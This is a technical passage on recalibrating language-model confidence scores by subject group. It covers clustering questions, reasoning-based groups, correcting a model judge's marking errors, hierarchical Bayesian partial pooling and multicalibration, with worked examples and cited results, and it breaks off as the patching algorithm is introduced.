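When questions have no subject labels, software can group them by meaning. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, so that similar questions lie close together, and a clustering algorithm finds the dense regions. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) reduced the embeddings to 20 dimensions, fitted a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. They assigned each question to every cluster for which its membership probability was at least the average for that cluster. On MMLU this gave 39 groups, and 37.7% of questions belonged to more than one. The groups matched the official subjects fairly well. For example, one contained 62 of the 63 high-school chemistry questions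 and 28 of the 31 college ones.

Clustering works on any collection of questions, but an algorithm chooses the groups, not a person. A subject with 20 questions out of 820 may well end up inside a larger cluster on commercial law. The algorithm also assigns a question on a new subject to the nearest existing clusters, even if none of them fits.

Cluster membership is uncertain, so a question that is 60% likely to concern shipping and 40% likely to concern insurance can count either entirely as shipping, or as 0.6 of a shipping question and 0.4 of an insurance one. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024) analyse both options in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, for predictions made one after another. They find that the obvious procedure, identifying the clusters and then calibrating within them, requires well-separated clusters. Calibrating for all plausible clusterings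 at once does not, and it also learns faster. Under the error rates they derive, halving the average error takes four times as many answers with this method, compared with eight times as many with the obvious procedure.

Another option is to ask a model yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Detommaso and colleagues suggest asking whether it needs at least high-school knowledge, whether it concerns mathematics or whether it is ambiguous. The resulting groups have readable definitions and may overlap, and adding a group takes only a new question. However, annotation adds cost and delay to every live answer, and the annotations are only as good as the model making them. Replacing that model can also change the groups unnoticed, so the model version and annotation prompt need to stay fixed.

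Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and features of that text can also define groups, such as whether it expresses doubt or retracts an earlier claim. These features can distinguish between answers within one subject, which topic groups cannot do. The reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and a check described in it may be faulty, but a feature only has to correlate consistently with errors to be useful for recalibration. This method requires access to the reasoning, and retraining may change how the model writes.

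It is easy to define more groups than the labels can support. With 3,000 labelled answers in 30 subjects, each subject has 100. If the model spreads its answers over five confidence values, each value has about 20 answers per subject, as few as maritime law had in total. Corrections fitted to so few answers partly reflect chance. The timing of the choice also matters, because a search through the labelled answers for groups with large errors will always find some. Fedorova and colleagues therefore built their topic groups on a separate sample, using only the questions.

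### Adding reasoning groups to topics

Fedorova and colleagues tested whether reasoning groups improve scores that multicalibration has already corrected by topic. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro and short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Its accuracy ranged from 83% on MMLU to 21% on PopQA. The starting score was P(True), so the results may not apply to stated confidence.

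A larger model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it. These included whether it seriously considers at least two answers, whether it rules out an option for a stated reason and whether it checks a key step independently. The researchers then ran multicalibration, which repeatedly corrects the group and score level with the largest error, on topic groups, reasoning groups or both. The Brier scores on held-out answers were:

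| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group of all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The simplest correction, which ignores groups, produced between 65% and 86% of the total improvement. Adding reasoning groups to topics then lowered the Brier score by 4.5% on PopQA, 11.3% on MMLU, 12.4% on TriviaQA and 15.0% on MMLU-Pro.

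Adding reasoning groups to topic groups hardly changed calibration within topics. On MMLU, the squared calibration error averaged over topics was 0.008 with topic groups alone and 0.010 with both. The gain therefore came mostly from better separating right answers from wrong ones within a topic. Using reasoning groups alone risked poor calibration in some subjects. In the worst PopQA topic, the squared calibration error was 0.192 with reasoning groups alone and 0.090 with topic groups, equivalent to typical errors in the score of about 0.44 and 0.30. Chance inflates both figures in small topics.

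Scores corrected by topic alone can appear well calibrated because errors within the topic cancel out. In MMLU's computer-security group, the held-out answers with corrected scores between 0.7 and 0.8 had an average score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. Where the reasoning had seriously considered several answers, accuracy was 50.0% at an average score of 75.6%. For the other 53 answers, accuracy was 90.6% at an average score of 76.4%.

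These percentages imply 87 answers, 34 of them with several candidates in the reasoning. A review threshold of 0.7 would pass all 87 without review, including 22 errors. Checking only the 34 would catch 17 of those errors. The 95% intervals for the two accuracies, 0.34 to 0.66 and 0.80 to 0.96, do not overlap. But the researchers picked this slice from a great many as an illustration, so the accuracy gap is probably larger than usual.

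They call topic groups externally important because a medical service, for example, needs reliable scores on medical questions whether or not the subject helps to predict errors. Reasoning groups, such as answers in which the model corrected itself, are internally important. Nobody needs a guarantee for those answers, but knowing about the correction can improve the score. It therefore makes sense to start with the groups for which people need reliable scores and add others only if they reduce error on held-out answers.

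That last check is necessary because extra groups can make scores worse. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new groups can lower the Brier score only if they offer a larger correction at some step or reveal errors that remain at the end. Even then, an improvement isn't guaranteed. In one of their examples, three equally common questions, A, B and C, have true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6 and starting scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With one group containing A and B, the algorithm changes the scores to 1, 0 and 0.2. If a group containing all three questions is added, the algorithm instead makes a larger correction that raises A and C from 0.2 to 0.8. All three questions then score 0.8, and the algorithm stops because the example uses a loose tolerance.

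The size of the gain depends on the annotator. With both kinds of groups, the Brier score on MMLU was 0.112 when Gemma4-31B annotated the reasoning, 0.121 when Qwen3-8B annotated its own and 0.124 with the smaller Qwen3-4B. Measuring the length of the reasoning and counting phrases such as "perhaps" and "however" gave 0.118 without any annotation calls, so this method is worth trying first. On a different task, predicting whether a response is unsafe, adding the same ten questions to topics lowered the Brier score only from 0.107 to 0.106. Adding five more questions about safety lowered it to 0.102.

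Corrections learned on one benchmark often worked poorly on another. The researchers tested all 12 transfers between the four benchmarks. Using both kinds of groups beat using topics alone every time, but never matched a correction fitted to the target benchmark. The correction learned on MMLU-Pro came close on MMLU, with a Brier score of 0.119 against 0.112 for the fitted correction. The correction learned on MMLU did much worse on PopQA, with 0.259 against 0.109. Using topics alone for that transfer gave 0.468, which was worse than the raw score. From PopQA to MMLU, even using both kinds of groups was worse than the raw score (0.269 against 0.233).

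Reasoning groups alone transferred better than the combination in 11 of the 12 cases, probably because the old topics fit new questions badly, while "expresses uncertainty" keeps its meaning. Qwen3-8B wrote all the answers, so the experiment did not test transfer to another model. The paper's main caveat is that the method needs labelled answers that represent the intended use.

### Marking the answers

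Human grading is the usual standard, but it needs written rules. Graders need to know, for example, whether an answer that states the law correctly but cites the wrong article counts as correct, and who decides when they disagree. Otherwise, a difference between two subjects may only reflect a difference between their graders.

Grading only low-confidence answers leaves confident errors uncounted. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divide answers into bands by stated confidence, draw at random from each band and weight the results by band size. This gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy even if the confidence is badly calibrated. In their simulations with GPT-5.5 and 200 labels, the estimate's typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each band received labels in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when all bands received equal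 numbers. Simple random sampling would give about 2.8 points, so the gain from proportional bands is modest. Equal numbers may still be better for a calibration curve, which also needs labels at rarely used confidence levels.

Llewellyn and colleagues note that near-duplicates add little information, so labelling questions about new shipping contracts is also more useful than labelling more questions about an old one.

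Automatic matching takes little effort but can make errors that depend on the subject. For multiple-choice questions, Fedorova and colleagues compared the chosen letter with the answer key, which is reliable if the key is right. For short answers, they standardised the text and required an exact match with a listed answer or alias. This marks a correct answer as wrong if its wording is missing from the list. Detommaso and colleagues labelled TriviaQA answers by word overlap, which can mark a wrong answer as correct, since "the 1763 Treaty of Paris" shares most of its words with "the 1783 Treaty of Paris". If answers in one subject are longer or more varied, exact matching will make the model look overconfident there, and recalibration will lower confidence scores that were right.

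### Correcting a model judge

A model judge can mark free-form answers in bulk, but its errors distort the accuracy in each subject differently. Let θ be the true share correct, s the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and a the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. The judge then accepts a share

q = sθ + a(1 − θ)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a judge with s = 0.9 and a = 0.3 as their main example. Applied to the three subjects in which the model always states 0.9, it would give:

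| Subject | True share correct | Share accepted by the judge | Stated minus true | Stated minus accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.95 | 0.87 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.81 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Maritime law | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.30 | +0.24 |

The judge understates high accuracies and overstates low ones, which shrinks the differences between subjects. In history, this makes an underconfident model appear overconfident. Marking more answers with the same judge does not correct these errors.

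A small set of answers marked by both people and the judge can supply s and a. Solving the equation above then gives the corrected accuracy:

θ = (q − a) / (s − a)

For maritime law this gives (0.66 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.60, which is the true accuracy. The correction works even if the human-marked set has a different accuracy from the answers of interest, provided that s and a are the same in both. Adding the average difference between human and judge marks is simpler, but the result can be wrong when the accuracies differ. In history that difference is 0.95 − 0.87 = 0.08, and adding it to the maritime law figure would give 0.74, which is further from the true accuracy than the uncorrected 0.66.

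The human-marked set has to be large enough, because errors in s and a carry over into the result. If the judge marks M answers and people mark n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect ones, the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy is

[q(1 − q)/M + θ²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − θ)²a(1 − a)/n₀] / (s − a)²

A larger M shrinks only the first term. With unlimited judging and 100 human marks of each kind, the 95% margin for maritime law is about ±0.08. If people graded 200 random maritime law answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be about ±0.07.

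This result is common with real judges. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers on MMLU-Pro. Human labels would have been more useful for calibrating the judge than for grading answers directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a harder benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the answer key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as the judge would have required four times as many human labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 was right 81% of the time, so even a judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the key that often. A judge's usefulness depends on the gap between s and a. These comparisons also favour the judge, because they ignore the work of finding enough incorrect answers for people to mark.

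Under Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally reliable on correct and incorrect answers must be right at least 85% of the time to beat direct grading when half the answers are correct, and at least 93% of the time when nine-tenths are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

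The judge may also be worse in some subjects than in others, which can bias recalibration by subject. Suppose it accepts 60% of incorrect maritime law answers instead of 30%. It would then accept 78% of all maritime law answers, and a correction using the overall rate of 0.3 would estimate accuracy at 0.80 instead of the true 0.60. The same problem arises within a subject if the judge accepts incorrect answers more often when their confidence scores are high. Estimating s and a separately for each subject and score avoids the bias, but requires the human labels that the judge was meant to save.

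Partial pooling is a possible compromise. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) describes a version for judges that score from 1 to 5. For each grading criterion, it fits a line from the judge's scores to the reference scores, then pulls the lines towards a common average so that a criterion with only five paired scores can use information from the others. A slope below about 0.3 suggests that the judge barely tracks human grades and needs replacing or a better prompt. In a test with 100 paired scores, the linear correction reduced the average error from 0.71 points to less than 0.08. But the test used a simulated judge, GPT-4 scores in place of human grades, and only one criterion, so it did not show whether pooling works across subjects.

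## Recalibrating with a hierarchical Bayesian model

Partial pooling can correct both a judge's marks and confidence scores. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, a subject with many labels gets a calibration curve that follows its own answers closely, while one with few labels gets a curve near the average of the others. Maritime law, with its 20 labels, gets a steadier score than the raw 0.60, but that score is too high if the model really is unusually bad at maritime law.

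### A curve for each subject

The usual starting point is a logistic curve, which works on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2.2 for p = 0.9. For an answer in subject g with score s, the curve is

log-odds of being correct = α_g + β_g × log(s / (1 − s))

The intercept α_g raises or lowers every score in the subject, and the slope β_g spreads the scores out or draws them towards the middle. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 leave scores unchanged. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, which suits an overconfident model. Any positive slope leaves AUROC within the subject unchanged.

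Fitting each curve separately would give maritime law an intercept and slope based on 20 answers. The hierarchical model adds the assumption that the intercepts and slopes of all subjects come from common distributions:

α_g ~ Normal(μ_α, σ_α) and β_g ~ Normal(μ_β, σ_β)

The means μ describe the typical subject, and the standard deviations σ describe how much subjects differ. Subjects share nearly the same curve when σ_α and σ_β are close to 0, and their curves can differ widely when both are large. The model estimates all four numbers, so the labelled answers influence how strongly it pools information across subjects.

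These four numbers need priors, which are probability distributions describing their plausible values before the labels are seen. A natural choice centres μ_α on 0 and μ_β on 1, so the starting assumption is that scores need no correction. The priors for the standard deviations should allow subjects to be very similar or clearly different. Bayes' rule then combines the priors with the labelled answers into a posterior, a joint distribution over all the intercepts, slopes, means and standard deviations.

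The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so software draws several thousand sets of values from it. To recalibrate the score of a new maritime law answer, the software computes the curve's value at that score for each draw. The average of these values is the new score, and the middle 95% of them give its interval. The interval is for the share correct among all maritime law answers with the same original score, not for the chance that this one answer is right, which cannot be determined under Barber's theorem. A subject with no labels gets its curve from the common distributions alone, so its intervals are usually wide.

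### Three subjects with partial pooling

In the running example, the model always states 0.9, so the labels give only one point on each curve, which isn't enough to estimate the slopes. We therefore estimate just one accuracy per subject. Suppose subjects' true accuracies follow a Beta(18, 2) distribution, which has a mean of 0.9. This prior has the same effect as 20 earlier answers in each subject, 18 of them correct. A full hierarchical model would estimate the 18 and the 2 from many subjects, but fixing them makes the mechanism easier to see.

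If k of n labelled answers are correct, the posterior for the subject's accuracy is Beta(18 + k, 2 + n − k). Its mean is a weighted average of the subject's own share correct and 0.9:

(18 + k) / (20 + n) = w × k/n + (1 − w) × 0.9, where w = n / (n + 20)

| Subject | Share correct | Weight w | Recalibrated score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 380 of 400 = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.948 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
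| Mathematics | 340 of 400 = 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.852 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Maritime law | 12 of 20 = 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.61 to 0.87 |

The accuracy estimates for history and mathematics hardly change. The estimate for maritime law moves halfway from the observed 0.60 to 0.9, and its interval is a third narrower than the Wilson interval of 0.39 to 0.78. The new interval excludes 0.60 because the posterior probability that the true accuracy is 0.60 or lower is only 2%.

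On average this is an improvement. Across many subjects with 20 labels each and true accuracies that follow Beta(18, 2), pooling halves the mean squared error of the estimated accuracy, from 0.0043 to 0.0021. For any one subject, the benefit depends on its true accuracy:

| True accuracy | Average pooled score | Typical error of raw share | Typical error of pooled score | How often the 95% interval contains the truth |
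|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.067 | 0.034 | over 99% |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.089 | 0.067 | 93% |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.102 | 0.112 | 76% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.110 | 0.160 | 40% |

The typical error here is the root mean squared error over repeated samples of 20 answers. Pooling reduces it for any true accuracy between about 0.73 and 0.97. If the model's true accuracy in maritime law is 0.60, pooling overstates it by 15 percentage points on average, and most of the intervals exclude the true value. Such failures matter a great deal to a shipping lawyer, but they barely affect the average error across subjects, because under Beta(18, 2) fewer than one subject in a thousand has accuracy that low.

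Weaker evidence makes the overstatement worse. If the 20 maritime law questions come from four contracts and carry less information than seven independent answers, w falls to 0.25 and the score rises to 0.825. A review threshold of 0.8 would then exempt every maritime law answer from review, because less is known about the subject. Comparing the threshold with the lower end of the interval instead of the score would keep these answers under review.

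### What the intervals guarantee

The 95% in these intervals is an average over subjects, and it depends on the common distribution having the right shape. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, worked out how far the average can fall when the shape is wrong. They studied empirical Bayes methods, which estimate the common distribution from the data and then treat it as known. For an estimate Y with sampling variance σ², the usual pooled estimate is

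μ + w(Y − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here μ is the overall mean and τ² is the variance of the true values across groups. The pooled estimate has a low average error even if the true values are not normally distributed, but the interval around it is less robust to non-normality. For some non-normal distributions, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contain only 74%. This shortfall can be largest when pooling is strong, as it is for the subjects with the fewest labels.

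Armstrong and colleagues also constructed wider intervals that contain at least 95% of the true values on average, whatever the shape of the distribution, provided there are enough groups to estimate its spread and the weight of its tails. When w is at least 0.1, these intervals are at most 11.4% longer than the standard ones would be if the normal assumption held. Because the guarantee is still an average over groups, a company with 100 subjects could expect about 95 of its intervals to contain the true value, but the interval for a particular subject, such as maritime law, might not.

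Better statistical methods will not remove this limitation. Armstrong and colleagues note that, by an older theorem, intervals with 95% coverage for every group can be at most 15% shorter on average than ordinary unpooled intervals. Large gains in precision for small subjects therefore require giving up guaranteed 95% coverage for each subject.

Medical statisticians face the same trade-off when they estimate how well a drug works in different groups of patients. Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024), in *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, simulated trials with 1,000 patients and 25 subgroups under six scenarios, from identical effects everywhere to large differences. Their Bayesian model used a horseshoe prior, which pulls small differences strongly towards zero but has long tails, so that it can leave large differences almost untouched.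 They called a subgroup heterogeneous if its true effect was more than about 10% away from the effect in all patients. These were 29 of the 150 combinations of subgroup and scenario. Errors are on the scale of the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients relapse or die under two treatments:

| Method | Typical error, all subgroups | Typical error, heterogeneous subgroups | Average bias, heterogeneous subgroups |
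|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Horseshoe prior | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| One estimate for everyone | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Pooling greatly reduced the average error, but nearly all of the improvement was in subgroups that resembled the rest. In heterogeneous subgroups, it mostly replaced random error with bias. The horseshoe model's 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time on average across all subgroups, but 89% in heterogeneous ones and 78% in the worst case. Coverage for the intervals from separate estimates stayed between 94% and 97% throughout.

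A follow-up, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026), suggests that pooling is still a good way to find the weakest group. In one simulated scenario, a drug failed in one subgroup and worked in all the others. Pooled estimates ranked that subgroup last in 63% to 67% of trials, compared with 51% for separate estimates, which often put a small subgroup last by chance. For whichever subgroup ranked last, separate intervals contained the true effect only 81% of the time, compared with 89% to 93% for pooled intervals. For the subgroup in which the drug actually failed, separate intervals did better, with 95% coverage compared with 73% to 93% for pooled ones. By analogy, a pooled model may be better for choosing which subject to label next, and a separate estimate may be a useful check once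 that subject has been chosen.

Pooling may help less on real data than in simulations. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted a range of survey responses for each person, aiming to include the actual response 90% of the time in each of 12 demographic groups. For their best predictor, the gap between the best-covered and worst-covered groups averaged 13.5 percentage points when one cutoff determined which responses to include for everyone. Using a separate cutoff for each group widened the gap to 14.7 points. Pulling each group's cutoff towards the common one, with weight n/(n + 50) on the group's own data, where n is the group's sample size, reduced it to 13.3 points. Pooling thus avoided the wider gap caused by fitting small groups separately, but was hardly better than ignoring the groups.

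### Beta calibration with ten labels

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, applied hierarchical recalibration with very few labels. They used tables of data about people, such as census, credit and criminal records, and conventional classifiers, not language models. Their goal was to estimate how much a classifier's accuracy differs between two demographic groups. A score s in their work is the predicted probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person has a high income. They corrected it with a beta calibration curve:

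f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s)))

If a and b are equal, this is the logistic curve above, with intercept c and slope a. Different values of a and b let the correction differ between scores near 0 and scores near 1. Each group g has its own curve, with parameters from common distributions:

log a_g ~ N(μ_a, σ_a), log b_g ~ N(μ_b, σ_b), c_g ~ N(μ_c, σ_c)

The logarithms keep a and b positive, so a higher score never becomes a lower one. The priors were

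μ_a, μ_b ~ N(0, 0.4), μ_c ~ N(0, 2), σ_a, σ_b ~ TN(0, 0.15), σ_c ~ TN(0, 0.75)

where TN is a normal distribution cut off at zero to keep the spreads positive. Ji and colleagues used these priors in every experiment. With 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples, the computation took about 30 seconds on a desktop computer.

In each experiment they hid all but a few labels, fitted the curves and applied them to the scores of the unlabelled examples to estimate accuracy in each group. On census data split by race, with a small neural network and ten labels in total, the calibration model's estimate of the difference in accuracy between groups was off by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Counting correct predictions was off by 16.5 points, and a Bayesian estimate from the labels alone by 18.5. With 20 labels, the calibration model was off by 4.4 points and the Bayesian estimate from labels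 alone by 16.1. With ten labels, the calibration model had the lowest error in all 40 combinations of classifier, dataset and attribute, though its errors ranged from 1.0 to 14.6 points.

Pooling between groups explains little of this success. Bayesian curves fitted separately to each group did slightly better on the same ten-label census test, with an error of 3.2 points. Ji and colleagues found the two versions comparable in most cases, but the separate curves occasionally produced very large errors that pooling avoided. Most of the gain came from the scores of the unlabelled examples and priors that initially assume those scores are roughly right. A language model that writes 0.9 or 0.95 for nearly every answer provides much less of this information, so ten labels will probably help less with stated confidence than they did with these classifiers.

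The 95% intervals for the difference between groups were conservative at first and became less so as labels accumulated. For the neural network, they contained the truth in 93% to 100% of runs with ten labels and in 92% to 99% with 100. Ji and colleagues suspect the cause is that the curve has slightly the wrong shape, in which case more labels narrow the interval around the best curve of that shape without bringing the curve closer to the truth. The logistic version performed about as well as full beta calibration, so starting with the simpler curve is reasonable.

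### Hierarchical models of language model accuracy

Recent hierarchical models for language models mostly estimate accuracy rather than recalibrate confidence, though the QA-calibration method includes a hierarchical scaling step for confidence scores. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for estimating success rates when questions are grouped into benchmarks and benchmarks into broader domains. The software fits regressions on the log-odds scale with partial pooling, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Its developers recommend it particularly when an evaluation has fewer than 20 results.

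*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that such hierarchical regressions gave less biased estimates of performance than simpler methods on question-answering benchmarks. On a benchmark of longer tasks, the regressions' estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters of results. This supports pooling as a way to measure accuracy by subject. Adding the log-odds of stated confidence as a predictor would turn a HiBayES regression into the recalibration model described above, but good accuracy estimates do not show that its confidence scores would be calibrated.

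*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) describes HIP-LLM, a model that closely resembles the running example. The accuracy of each subject in a domain follows a Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν) distribution, where μ is the average accuracy and ν sets the strength of pooling. The running example fixes these at 0.9 and 20, while HIP-LLM puts priors on both and estimates them. It also weights subjects by how often they come up in use, so the overall figure reflects real demand instead of a benchmark's mix of subjects.

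HIP-LLM can predict the chance that a run of answers contains no errors. Under the pooled posterior for maritime law, the chance that the next five answers are all correct is 0.26. If the true accuracy is 0.60, that chance is only 0.08. A lawyer who relies on five answers in one document would then be about a third as likely to have five correct answers as the pooled model predicts.

### Which subjects should inform each other

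Pooling assumes that subjects are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known before labelling indicates which ones will need larger corrections. The corrections may still differ a lot between subjects. If an expert expects the model to do worse in maritime law than in history, the two are not exchangeable, and the common distribution pulls the estimate for maritime law towards the wrong value.

HIP-LLM deals with this by sharing information only between subjects in the same domain, such as programming in Python and in C++. It treats different domains, such as programming and law, as independent. Under that rule, maritime law would draw on contract law and tax law but not on history or mathematics. This grouping is plausible but needs checking for each model. In Cacioli's comparison of 33 models, subjects in the same group were no more alike in AUROC than subjects in different groups, though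 the same may not hold for calibration.

Another response is to include what the expert knows. Armstrong and colleagues pull each estimate towards a prediction based on the group's characteristics instead of towards the overall mean. Suppose that specialised legal subjects average 0.70. A prior of the same strength centred there, Beta(14, 6), gives maritime law a score of (14 + 12)/40 = 0.65 instead of 0.75. Other possible subject-level predictors include the language of the questions and how often the model repeats its answer when asked again. Exchangeability then has to hold only for the differences between subjects that the predictors don't explain. However, estimating a predictor's effect takes many subjects, and three would be far too few.

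The number of labels for a subject may be a useful predictor. Questions on rare subjects are probably harder for a model trained on little text about them, and random sampling also yields few labels for them. The standard method then pulls the hardest subjects most strongly towards the easy ones. Armstrong and colleagues' basic intervals assume that the spread of true values around the prediction is unrelated to the precision of the estimates. Where this is doubtful, they suggest estimating the spread separately for groups with similar precision.

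### Priors, checks and heavier tails

The less data a subject has, the more its score depends on the prior. Keeping the prior mean at 0.9 but changing its strength gives:

| Prior strength, in answers | History | Mathematics | Maritime law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.949 | 0.851 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.852 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.940 | 0.860 | 0.85 |

A hierarchical model estimates how strongly to pool subjects from the variation between them, but with few subjects the estimate depends heavily on the prior for that variation. The same dependence appears in a lymphoma trial that Wolbers and colleagues reanalysed in 2026. The low-risk patients had a hazard ratio of 1.17, meaning they did worse on the new treatment. Six reasonable combinations of model and prior gave pooled estimates for this group from 0.68 to 0.89, all in favour of the treatment. The group had only 40 relapses or deaths, so the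 reversal may well be right, but it depends heavily on the pooling assumption.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues show this dependence by using a range of priors and reporting the resulting range of posteriors. For the table above, their method would give 0.66 to 0.85 for maritime law and 0.940 to 0.949 for history. Because the range for maritime law is wide, collecting more labels for it would help more than further modelling.

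The model needs a separate level for dependence between answers, or it will overstate how much information the labels provide. Llewellyn and colleagues estimate the number of clusters of similar prompts from the data and give each cluster one success rate. On the four sets of attack prompts, this reduced prediction error by 4% to 73% compared with models that ignored the clusters. Their results changed little across vague priors for the number of clusters but were sensitive to very specific ones. For maritime law, the equivalent is a term for each shipping contract.

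A posterior predictive check can reveal a common distribution that is too narrow. The software simulates new marked answers from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones on a chosen feature, such as the lowest share correct in any subject. Under Beta(18, 2), a subject with 20 labels has a 1.2% chance of 12 or fewer correct answers. With three such subjects, the chance that at least one does this badly is about 4%, so seeing it is a reason to doubt the prior. With 57 subjects the chance is about 50%, so the same result would be unremarkable. The check can also test the shape of the curve by comparing simulated and real accuracy at each confidence level, but in a subject with 20 answers it will detect only large problems.

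If the check suggests that a few subjects are very different from the rest, a prior with heavier tails is a natural remedy. Suppose accuracy follows Beta(18, 2) for 90% of subjects and is uniform between 0 and 1 for the other 10%. Maritime law's result of 12 correct out of 20 is seven times as probable in the second group, which raises the chance that it belongs there from 10% to 44%. Its score drops from 0.75 to 0.68, with an interval of about 0.42 to 0.86 that includes 0.60. The scores for history and mathematics stay at 0.948 and 0.852.

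Heavier-tailed priors reduce the problem but don't solve it. The clinical-trial model with a worst coverage of 78% already had a heavy-tailed prior. In the follow-up, models with the horseshoe prior identified the subgroup in which the drug failed in 65% of simulated trials, compared with 62% for normal priors, and the two priors otherwise performed similarly. Whatever the prior, 20 answers are often too few to distinguish an unusual subject from an unlucky sample.

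### Overlapping groups

A maritime law question that asks for a date belongs to two groups, and a model with one curve per subject misses the second. A model with crossed effects adds a term for each group that the answer belongs to:

log-odds of being correct = α + α_subject + α_date + β × log(s / (1 − s))

The date term applies to date questions in every subject, so 100 history questions about dates also help estimate the correction for the few in maritime law. This assumes that asking for a date shifts the log-odds by the same amount in all of them. A shift of −1 would lower a score of 0.95 in history to 0.87 and a score of 0.75 in maritime law to 0.52. If dates are harder in one subject than in another, the model needs a further term for dates in that subject, and there may be very few labels to estimate it from.

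The 25 subgroups in Wolbers and colleagues' simulation overlapped in this way because each patient belonged to several, such as one for sex and one for age. Their model included a term for every subgroup, predicted outcomes for each patient and averaged the predictions within each subgroup. The estimates for single subgroups stayed accurate even when the simulated data contained a combined effect that the model left out. This is encouraging for date questions as a whole, but a model that omits such an effect could still be wrong about date questions within maritime law.

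Fitting all the overlapping groups together also requires a stronger form of exchangeability, because the model treats the effects of subjects, languages and question formats as draws from one distribution. Wolbers and colleagues compared this approach with fitting a separate model for each way of dividing the patients. The joint model tended to have a lower average error and depended less on the prior, because it had more groups for estimating the spread of effects. But in the subgroup where the drug failed, its intervals contained the true value only 73% to 81% of the time, compared with 82% to 93% for the separate models. A compromise would be to give subjects one common distribution and question formats another.

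Wolbers and colleagues prove in an appendix to the 2024 paper that if a logistic regression has a term for every group and no pooling, its average prediction in each group equals the share of positive outcomes in the data used to fit it, even when groups overlap. For confidence scores, this is multiaccuracy on the labelled answers. Pooling gives up this match to reduce random error, which is why the 20 maritime law answers have a score of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.60. Whether to accept that gap depends on whether 20 answers are better evidence about maritime law than the other subjects are, and the hierarchical model relies on an assumption about this.

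## Recalibrating with multicalibration

Multicalibration checks the scores in every listed group and does not assume that the groups are similar. Good results in history therefore can't hide an error in maritime law, provided that the list includes maritime law and the tolerance is tight enough. But the method corrects a small subject using only that subject's answers, so a correction based on 20 answers has the full sampling error of a sample that small.

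### What the definition requires

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define scores as calibrated in a group, with tolerance α, if for every score v, the group's answers with that score have an average probability of being correct within α of v. Up to a share α of the group may break this rule, because some scores occur too rarely to check. The scores are α-multicalibrated if they meet this condition in every group of the collection. With α = 0.05, roughly 85% to 95% of the maritime law answers that score 0.9 must be correct, and so must the same share of history answers and answers to date questions with that score.

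The tolerance limits the average error among answers with the same score, however few there are. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a limit on their total error would be easy to evade by using many scores with only a few answers each.

Detommaso and colleagues use a squared-error form of the definition instead. Let Δ be the share correct minus the score, among the answers in group g that have that score. The scores are α-multicalibrated if, in every group,

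average of Δ² over the answers in g < α / P(g)

where P(g) is the group's share of all answers. If the only group contains every answer, this is ordinary calibration with a tolerance. With enough labels the guarantee is distribution-free, but Detommaso and colleagues warn that it does not cover prompts that someone writes to defeat it.

### Why patching works

The basic algorithm rounds every score to a grid with a spacing of about α and then repeats three steps:

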